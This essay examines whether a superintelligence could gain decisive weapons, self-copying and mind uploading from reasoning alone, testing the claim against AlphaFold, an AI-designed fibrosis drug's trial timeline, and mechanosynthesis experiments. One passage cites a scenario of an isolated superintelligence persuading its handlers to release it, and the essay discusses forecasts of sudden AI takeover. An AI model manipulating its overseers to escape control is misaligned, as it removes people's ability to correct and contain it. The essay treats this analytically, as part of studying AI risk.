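# Whether a superintelligence would gain advanced weapons, self-replication and mind uploading from intelligence alone

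## The claim and what it leaves unstated

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, most likely a computer program, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Many people who write about superintelligence expect that it would soon acquire powers now found only in science fiction: weapons no army could counter, machines that copy themselves, and mind uploading, which means running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. Hopes for an end to disease and fears of human extinction both depend heavily on that expectation. It could be right about some of these powers and wrong about others, because each requires a different mix of thinking and things that thinking alone cannot supply, such as refined materials, measurements and physical labor.

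The subject gained a large audience suddenly. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the writer Noah Smith (2026) dates the change to the second week of September 2026, when a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and made national news. Since then the general press has been arguing over how a program could physically do what people in the field fear.

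### Where the list of powers comes from

The argument usually starts from the statistician I. J. Good's definition, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), of a machine that would greatly outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded, in a line still quoted, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument to that passage. The argument depends on design being an intellectual activity. The definition therefore covers designing a better computer chip, but not making one, which takes a factory.

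The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the list of powers in roughly its present form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which could do only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loose a grouping to count as a single intellect. Bostrom thought it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can already foresee. His examples include advanced weaponry, "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", self-reproducing space probes, an end to ageing and disease, and mind uploading.

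In the 2003 list, Bostrom presents all of these as applications of a single technology, mature molecular manufacturing. Most of the literature calls it molecular nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machinery that builds objects by putting atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Nobody has built that either. The items on the list therefore all depend on one prediction, and if molecular nanotechnology turned out to be slow to develop or infeasible, the weapons and the uploads would have to be developed some other way. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) listed the items without tying them to a common technology and wrote that a superintelligence could develop them quickly. Copying has a separate and simpler basis. An artificial mind is software, as Bostrom points out, so once one exists, making another costs almost nothing, provided there is hardware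 to hold it.

Later versions of the argument add a claim about motive. Better tools help a system pursue almost any large goal, whether curing a disease or making paperclips without end, and a tool that can rearrange matter at the molecular scale using few resources helps with nearly everything. One would therefore expect a superintelligence without rivals to push towards technological maturity, a state in which it has developed nearly every useful technology that the laws of physics permit. It might still forgo a technology that uses more resources than it yields or that threatens the system's own stability. A more important limit of the argument is that a motive to build molecular machines is not evidence that anyone, or anything, could build them soon.

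Whether a superintelligence would have advanced weapons depends partly on how the term is defined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Under that definition, a system without superior weapons would not qualify as a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition is about intellect, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence would have such weapons.

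MIRI makes a separate and fairly strong case that machine ability will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days, without studying any human games. But a program can play itself at Go millions of times because the rules are complete and a game takes almost no time or resources, and neither is true of developing weapons or scanning brains.

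### From brains to power

The core inference is an analogy with other animals. Bostrom observes that humans came to dominate them through intelligence, not muscle or sharp teeth. Nothing in physics fixes intelligence at the human level, so a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's should find technologies that we can't foresee, just as a chimpanzee couldn't foresee a rifle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defends this inference against readers who associate intelligence with professors. He argues that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between an amoeba and a human. Social skill and business sense also come from the brain, he argues, which is why chimpanzees do not run companies. He rejects the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun because it treats guns "as if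 guns had grown on trees", when people had to invent them. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* makes the same point about money, which people have and mice don't because people imagined it into existence.

Human intelligence did produce guns and money, but the evidence that intelligence was *enough* to produce them is thinner. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, grants that the comparison with chimpanzees is compelling but objects that it is a sample of one. The timing is also a problem for the claim, because people had brains much like ours for at least tens of thousands of years before they had farms, and for thousands more before they had steam engines. Something besides raw brainpower was accumulating in the meantime: tested recipes, tools for making tools, trade and schools.

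Bostrom replies, in effect, that every invention and theory has passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect", and that brainpower is arguably the chief limit on the rate of progress. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an input can be indispensable without being the bottleneck (the slowest or scarcest input, which limits the whole however plentiful the others are). All the furniture in a house comes through the front door, for example, but the door seldom limits how quickly the house is furnished.

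Silk and porcelain illustrate how much a technology can depend on things other than intelligence. Romans paid high prices for Chinese silk but never learnt to make it. By the traditional account, Japan learnt only around AD 300, after an expedition seized silkworm eggs and four young Chinese women who knew how to make silk. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600. European potters had finished pieces to study but didn't master it until the eighteenth century. These cases don't set a limit on what a vastly better mind might have worked out from a scrap of cloth. But clever people did fail for centuries because they lacked the right insect, clay or practical skill. The core doubt about superintelligence generalises from cases like these, in which technologies needed experiments, materials and organisations as well as ideas.

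### Intelligence, knowledge and access

Suppose the boiler fails in a block of flats, and fixing it requires help from three people. A physicist who has never looked inside a boiler can reason from the symptoms to two or three likely faults and say which to check first. A retired heating engineer knows that a certain valve sticks on this model, and knows from long practice how hard to turn it before the stem snaps. The landlord understands nothing about heating but has the key to the cellar and an account with the parts supplier.

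The physicist brings intelligence in the narrow sense, which is skill at reasoning from given information and choosing what to try next. The engineer brings knowledge, the tested facts and working procedures already available. Some of that knowledge is in the manual, but the feel for the valve is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down. The landlord has access, meaning the actions one can actually take through accounts, money, people, laboratories, machines or authority.

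Each of these can partly substitute for the others, and most of the serious disagreement about superintelligence is over how much. A good enough physicist could learn how the boiler works from its manual, or persuade the landlord to hand over the key. However clever, the physicist couldn't get a spare part before the supplier expects it in March, but might find a repair that doesn't need the part.

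### Three readings, and the question of time

The claim that a superintelligence could design a decisive weapon or upload a mind "by intelligence alone" can mean quite different things. In the strict sense, the system has only its reasoning, the existing written record and computers to think with. It runs no new experiments and has no other machines or people to use. On this reading, the claim can fail for lack of a single measurement that is neither recorded nor implied by the record.

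A more generous reading lets the system do what an ordinary person can do online. It can earn and spend money, send messages, rent computers and hire help, so it can pay someone to take a measurement it lacks. The remaining obstacles are those that money and persuasion cannot remove. An even more generous reading gives the system control of laboratories, factories or robots. That makes the claim much easier to believe but also less remarkable, since people with laboratories and factories have already built terrible weapons.

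Writers often switch between readings of "intelligence alone" without saying so. Bostrom suggests that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it. That scenario begins close to intelligence alone but ends with as much access as the system can get from people, so much of what the phrase attributes to reasoning depends on persuasion. How much access a system could get that way is a separate dispute.

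The claim also depends on the timescale. It is hard to deny that a superintelligence would *eventually* develop whatever physics permits, and one could say nearly the same of human beings, given enough centuries. The claim that it would do so within weeks is much stronger, and forecasts of a sudden takeover that no one could counter depend on it. The literature tends to use words like "speedily" and "quickly" rather than give a figure. Bostrom does give one, days rather than years, for the passage from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence "with revolutionary applications". By including the applications, his figure combines how fast a program could become more intelligent with how fast anyone could build what it thinks of.

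Thinking can speed up far more than experiments can. According to Bostrom, an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A mind running at that speed would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. But a cell culture that needs a month would still need a month, long enough for the mind to do about 80,000 years of thinking. The mind would therefore have a strong reason to look for experiments it could skip. It is hard to know whether it could skip enough of them, and the answer may differ between chemistry and neuroscience.

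### Why the question goes case by case

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in July by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, criticizes a common kind of forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and, a year or two later, there is molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Its example is a passage by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Such a forecast makes two claims. The first is that automated research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts, which Epoch AI has looked into and finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could build the science-fiction technologies in a couple of years. This second claim amounts to saying that a shortage of very good workers is the main obstacle, and there is almost no research on it. A nuclear weapon is presumably much harder to develop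 than an axe, but few people have tried to work out how difficult individual technologies such as nanotechnology would be.

The proposed remedy is a procedure in three steps:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward.
2. State some assumptions about the AI: how capable the systems are, how many there are, how fast they run, and what physical equipment they control.
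3. Estimate how long those systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use up.

The middle step requires a forecaster to state how much access the system has, which the phrase "intelligence alone" tends to obscure. Parts of the procedure have precedents in exploratory engineering, where researchers work out a plausible route to a technology that nobody can yet build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying probes, starting from a design published in the 1980s, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. Such studies seldom include explicit assumptions about AI labour. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that does, Damon Binder's work on energy production in an economy with abundant robots.

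One objection is that the future is too uncertain for such predictions. Epoch AI responds with examples of successful ones. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Epoch AI admits that these examples were picked with hindsight. They also show that building a technology can take decades even after someone has correctly worked out that it is possible.

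The more serious objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI proposes modeling something weaker instead, a billion AI systems that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If a study shows that these systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems could too, and we don't need to know how the smarter ones think. If the study suggests that they probably could not, the debate can move to which particular abilities would change the answer.

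That reply seems right. A positive result also applies to anything smarter, but a negative one doesn't, because a better mind might find a route the study never considered. Anyone who still expects a superintelligence to succeed after a negative result needs to name the obstacle that greater insight would remove and explain how. The obstacles differ by technology. A program can copy itself onto any computer it can get into that has room to run it, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and emulating a human brain needs measurements that no one has yet taken. A sound answer about one of these may therefore be worthless for the other two.

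## Protein structures and new drugs: a test with a known outcome

Most of the powers on Bostrom's list are still hypothetical, so nobody can check the arguments about them against a result. Predicting the shapes of proteins is an exception. For decades it was a standard example of a problem that scientists could state exactly but didn't have the computing power to solve, and in 2020 a program largely solved it.

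A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Many chains are a few hundred amino acids long. In the cell, the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or digesting sugar. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids from the gene, but finding the shape takes much more work. Efforts to do so began in the early 1950s, when the British biologists John Kendrew and Max Perutz set out to model a protein in three dimensions, starting with a slab of sperm whale meat (McDonough 2024, *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*). The classic method is to grow a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from the way it scatters X-rays. A single structure can take months or years.

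The protein folding problem, in the sense that matters here, is to predict the shape from the order of the links alone.

### Why computation looked hopeless

In principle, a computer can calculate a protein's shape from physics. A simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second therefore takes about a trillion steps, and each step has to include thousands of atoms in the protein and more in the water around it. Small errors in the formulas for the forces can also lead to the wrong shape.

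Trying every possible shape would take far longer. If each link could take just three positions, a chain of 100 links would have 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need more than a billion billion times the age of the universe to check them all.

Theorists had also proved that standard simplified models of folding are NP-hard, which means that the time every known method needs grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, at least in the worst cases. Some people concluded that even a superintelligence would make little progress. Yudkowsky recalls hearing this in 2008, and he was fairly cautious himself. He considered structure prediction the hardest step toward molecular machines, and he argued only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins it had chosen for being predictable.

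But the pessimistic argument may not apply to the proteins in living things. These fold quickly, and no known physical process solves large NP-hard problems quickly, so they are presumably not the worst cases. It was still unclear whether anyone could find a fast way to predict their structures.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, found one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. It uses a neural network rather than a simulation of folding. A neural network is a program with millions of internal numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match known examples.

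AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for proteins in other organisms that are related to the new one. These provide indirect evidence about the new protein's shape. Suppose that links 20 and 90 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes link 20 bulkier may spoil the fit unless another mutation makes link 90 smaller, so across many species the two links tend to change together. Links that change together therefore probably touch.

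The network stores this evidence in two tables. One holds the related sequences, lined up position by position, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. Over 48 rounds, the network uses each table to update the other. It also repeatedly adjusts the pair entries in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.

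The final stage converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each link as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and rotates them until they form a structure. The network then takes its output as input and repeats the process several times. It also estimates how reliable the position of each link is. For a protein of 384 links, the network needs about one minute on a single graphics chip.

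The network's training data took much longer to produce. By then laboratories had spent half a century determining the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which they put in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If each structure took only six months, that is 50,000 years of laboratory work. DeepMind trained the network on the structures released by 30 April 2018, and the training took about eleven days. To get more training data, DeepMind had an early version of the network predict the shapes of some 356,000 other proteins, then trained a new version on a mixture of the confident predictions and the real structures. The largest of the sequence databases held 2.2 billion protein sequences.

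### The result and its limits

The test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions had improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and methods still failed on difficult proteins. At the fourteenth contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, measured over the best-fitting 95% of each structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

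The network greatly expanded the range of protein structures biologists could look up. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the links in human proteins. They used the network to extend predictions to almost every human protein, though its predictions were confident for only 58% of the links. In 2024 Jumper and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design.

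AlphaFold 2 left some of the problem unsolved. Its predictions were substantially less accurate when the databases held fewer than about 30 relatives of a protein, and for proteins whose shape comes mostly from contact with other proteins. It also predicts the finished shape but not how the chain folds into it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, but proteins that switch between several shapes are still difficult. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review from May 2026, credits structure prediction with supporting successful drug design when the target keeps mainly to one shape that a drug can bind to.

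Experimenters are also still needed. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a critical blog on AI in research, cites a study by Hill and Stein reporting that laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. That is a modest fall for a problem that a computer can often solve in minutes, although some of the remaining work presumably goes into the proteins that AlphaFold handles badly.

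### What the success is evidence for

People who expect a great deal from superintelligence can reasonably cite this case as evidence. Experts had thought that each new protein structure would need its own experiment, and a system far below superintelligence made many of those experiments unnecessary. Doubters had wrongly reasoned that if folding took too much computation to simulate, nobody could predict its outcome. Anyone who now argues that some other piece of chemistry is beyond a superintelligence because simulating it would take too much computation is making the same mistake.

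*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a forum post, argues instead that AlphaFold succeeded because of stored data and that the general folding problem is as hard as ever. Evolution has kept only a tiny, very orderly fraction of the possible proteins, built from a few thousand basic folds. Laboratories had sampled that fraction well, so a network could fill in the gaps between known examples. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, admires AlphaFold much more but also describes it as built on decades of experimental work.

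The post is right about the data, but it goes too far in saying that such a program is guaranteed to fail outside the proteins that evolution produced. Protein designers work outside that set every day. They invent chains with no natural relatives, use structure-prediction programs to discard the unpromising ones, and make the rest in the laboratory. Unlike someone studying a natural protein, a designer can drop a chain that looks hard to predict and try another, much as Yudkowsky supposed in 2008.

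A common task in protein design is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target protein. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) made binders for five targets. They tested fewer than a hundred designs for each target, and 19% of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

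At rates like these, someone who can make and test a few dozen proteins will usually get one that works. Without testing, the odds are much worse, particularly if the plan needs several new parts. If ten parts each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about one in a thousand. A superintelligence would surely have better odds per part, but it would need about 93% per part for an even chance that all ten work.

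Whether AlphaFold counts as a success for "intelligence alone" depends on when the system is assumed to start. In the strict sense of the term, a system may use the existing written record, which by 2018 included the Protein Data Bank, so predicting a new structure took no new experiments. Nobody knows whether a far better mind could have done it in 1960, with the laws of quantum mechanics but only one or two solved structures, and AlphaFold is no evidence that it could.

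### From a protein to a medicine

Knowing a protein's shape is a long way from having a cure. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a good example of the remaining steps, because AI had a large part in its design and the dates of its development are public. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early stages of the drug's development. Software ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue and the text of papers and grant applications. The top-ranked target was a protein called TNIK, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program then generated small molecules that should fit into a pocket in the protein and block it.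 The team took the shape of the pocket from crystal structures that other laboratories had published.

The first molecules bound TNIK strongly, as the software had designed them to do. But laboratory tests also showed that they dissolved poorly, that liver preparations broke them down too fast, and that they interfered with enzymes the body uses to process drugs. The chemists reworked them until they had a suitable candidate. This stage took about 18 months and, by the company's account in *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic*, cost about $2.6 million. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, and the company still makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in each of its own programmes. So AI greatly reduced the laboratory work but did not eliminate it.

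After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable up to approval. The table combines it with the dates of the earlier stages from Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, and everything in it after September 2026 is planned.

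| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target to drug candidate | second half of 2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
| Further preclinical work and safety tests in healthy volunteers | February 2021 to June 2023 | 28 months |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Analysis and preparation for Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
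| Enrolment of 320 patients in Phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treatment of the last patients, first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 months |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 months |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial had received a dose, and called the trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Under the timetable, approval would come about four years after that dose. By the company's own figures, AI saved between one year and two and a half years in a development process of about eleven years.

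### Why the trials take so long

A superintelligence might be unable to skip the trials by predicting their results. Insilico promotes its software partly for forecasting how trials will turn out, but it is still running the trial. The law requires one, and the Phase 2a results show a scientific reason for it too. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for the placebo. Thirty-five people over 12 weeks are too few to tell how well the drug works, and a more intelligent analyst would have no more data to work from.

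Some patients also stopped taking the drug because of liver damage or diarrhoea, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Several other drugs for the disease have looked promising and then failed in late trials in the past decade. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats rentosertib's benefit as unconfirmed.

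A better mind could use other evidence. The Phase 2a team found that blood levels of a protein involved in scarring fell in patients whose lungs improved, and researchers might one day use such markers to tell within weeks whether a drug works. But they would first have to check the marker against what eventually happens to patients, and no archive of human responses to new molecules compares with the Protein Data Bank.

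Waiting for the body to respond accounts for only part of the eleven years. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3, about 15 months in total. Much of the rest goes on finding patients, preparing trials and dealing with regulators. A system with money and persuasive power could open more hospitals to a trial and fill it sooner, and a drug with a very large effect could be tested on fewer patients. The system could also test hundreds of drugs in the same year. A system that can only think could do none of this, and even one with money would still have to wait out the year.

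Some of the more ambitious treatments would take longer to test. Zhavoronkov eventually wants to use drugs of this kind to treat ageing itself, which is also on Bostrom's list. Lung fibrosis worsens fast enough for a one-year trial to measure, but ageing is so slow that a trial that waited for people to live longer would take decades, unless researchers had an early marker they could trust.

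## Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, expected people to build the first molecular machines out of proteins. Designing a protein to order is now routine laboratory work, thanks partly to AlphaFold. In Drexler's plan, protein machines would then build other machines out of materials as stiff as diamond, which nobody has managed to do. The technologies on Bostrom's 2003 list depend on this second step.

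### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients and choosing conditions in which enough of the random collisions between molecules give the right product. Drexler wanted to replace these with aimed collisions, a process called mechanosynthesis. A tool would hold a reactive molecule at its tip and press it against one chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. Enough repetitions would produce a part with every atom in its planned place.

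*Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler's popular book, describes an "assembler", a programmable device of molecular size that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead describes fixed machinery, now called a nanofactory, in which rows of tiny devices would bond small molecules into parts and join the parts into larger ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group formed in 2000 to pursue the idea, imagines a box on a desk that needs electricity, cooling and a simple feedstock such as propane. GiveWell's June 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler said this later proposal does not include a universal assembler that can make any possible object.

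Small machines could work very fast because their parts move such short distances. If a robot arm a metre long makes one stroke a second, an arm ten million times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, makes ten million. *Nanosystems* assumes more than a million bonding operations per second for each device. Small machines would also be quick to copy because they contain few atoms. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler supposes an assembler of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It could build another assembler in about 17 minutes. *Nanosystems* describes whole production systems that could double their own equipment in less than three hours.

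The preference for diamond comes from heat. Every molecule jiggles, and a tool that jiggles too much will hit the wrong atom. The typical sideways error is

σ = √(kT/s)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the stiffness of the tool, meaning the force needed to push its tip a given distance aside. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A tool a hundred times softer, as biological molecules can be, strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance. Proteins could therefore be useful for getting started but would be poor tools for placing single atoms.

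### What living cells prove

A bacterium is a self-copying machine with molecular parts, and *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful. Inside it, ribosomes read genetic instructions and join amino acids one at a time into proteins, which is a kind of programmed assembly. So some molecular machines can copy themselves, and can do it quickly.

But cells work very differently from a nanofactory. Their parts are soft, float in water and mostly find one another by drifting. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions, have to flex to grip the molecules they work on. One sceptic argues in a forum post that there are physical reasons for this. Rigid parts can't flex, a microscopic machine could not pump out gas fast enough to keep a vacuum inside itself, and a machine with a diamond shell would have no easy way to open the shell and divide. The sceptic concludes that anything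 that solved all these problems would be a cell with some useless machinery attached.

Proponents usually answer that evolution has left most possible designs unexplored. It can only reach designs through a series of small changes that each leave a working organism, and it has not produced a jet engine or a silicon chip. A nanofactory also would not need to compete with bacteria in a pond, because its operators could keep it in a vacuum chamber and supply it with purified chemicals, as chipmakers do with their machines. The sceptic's points are strongest against machines that operate in the open. Cells show that soft replicators can work in water, but they are only weak evidence about whether stiff ones could work in a vacuum.

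### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize, made two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, is that a chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms, and the many arms needed to control them all would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that an atom that bonds to an arm firmly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place.

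Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. A ribosome has none, and it builds proteins reliably by bringing reactive molecules together in the right position. The tool only has to control the approach, because the forces between the atoms then complete the reaction. To avoid sticking, a designer can look for a tool that holds its cargo less strongly than the workpiece will.

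The argument resumed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that water-based biochemistry doesn't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or liquid, and that machinery would carry the molecules and press them together. Smalley thought this left out the hard part, because two molecules that meet may react in several ways, and steering them towards the right reaction takes a carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms, much like an enzyme.

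Smalley's "fat fingers" objection misread the proposal, but the last objection was fair. Drexler had calculations but no experiment in which a dry tool built a structure bond by bond.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached much the same view in a 2006 review requested by Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee did not point to any specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It still thought that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible.

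GiveWell reviewed the technology as part of the Open Philanthropy Project, which was looking for causes to fund. It found no scientific consensus, though most of the people it interviewed thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and a fellow advocate, Chris Phoenix, said developing it might take less than a decade with substantial investment and agreement on the route. The other three experts expected it to take longer. More than a decade has passed, but without the investment that Drexler and Phoenix had assumed.

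### Placing atoms one at a time

Scientists move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Its sharp needle hovers so close to a surface that a small current flows across the gap, and sweeping the needle back and forth produces a picture of the atoms. Moving the needle closer can drag an atom along. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms, and the US standards institute NIST later had a computer arrange atoms on copper without human help.

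*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The program learned from trial and reward which voltage, current and speed to use for each push. It arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a regular pattern on copper. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, which works out to about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule. The tip of the needle sometimes changed, and a person had to recondition it.

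Those molecules only rest on the copper, whereas a nanofactory would have to bond atoms into a solid. The Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies has published the most relevant results. *Mechanosynthesis*, a summary of the work, notes that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who started the Nanofactory Collaboration, co-wrote the company's main papers.

The tip of an ordinary needle has an uncertain shape, which makes its chemistry hard to control. CBN uses a flat silicon chip as the probe and scatters tall, upright molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a tiny needle that images the chip and can also react with it. After one molecule has reacted, the operators move the chip to a fresh one and continue at the same spot on the chip.

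In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) removed single hydrogen atoms from the chip by mechanical motion, without applying a voltage. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) added carbon atoms in pairs at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms, and they also lengthened some pairs into chains of four. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) added carbon and removed silicon on a silicon surface without the usual protective layer of hydrogen.

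| Operation | Paper | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Add a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
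| Lengthen the other pair | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin, redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin, redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 100 of 100 (100%) |

These rates are high for chemistry on single atoms but low for manufacturing. Cowie and colleagues make a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four successive steps. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps is 0.6%. Even a hundred successes in a hundred attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Building an assembler of a billion atoms would require a far lower error rate, or a way to find and repair errors. Blue and colleagues made a small start on repair by removing a stray silicon atom left by an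 earlier step.

The experiments also show that Smalley's objections can largely be overcome for these few reactions. The reactions needed only one tool at a time, so the "fat fingers" problem did not arise. Sticking was a problem on bare silicon, where the tool delivered its carbon only about half the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Preparing the site largely solved this.

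CBN hopes to sell this kind of manufacturing and has filed patents on it. The data behind the paper by Blue and colleagues are not public. Nobody has yet used the method to make a moving part, or a tool that could make another tool, so the biography of a company scientist in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* goes too far in presenting the 2026 results as settling feasibility.

### One probe and a speck of diamond

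Speed is an even bigger problem than accuracy. A cube of diamond a tenth of a millimetre wide, about the smallest thing most people can see, contains roughly 180 million billion atoms. If a single probe placed one atom a minute without error, which is more than the Oak Ridge machine can do, building the cube would take over 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe. At Drexler's million atoms a second, it would still take more than 5,000 years.

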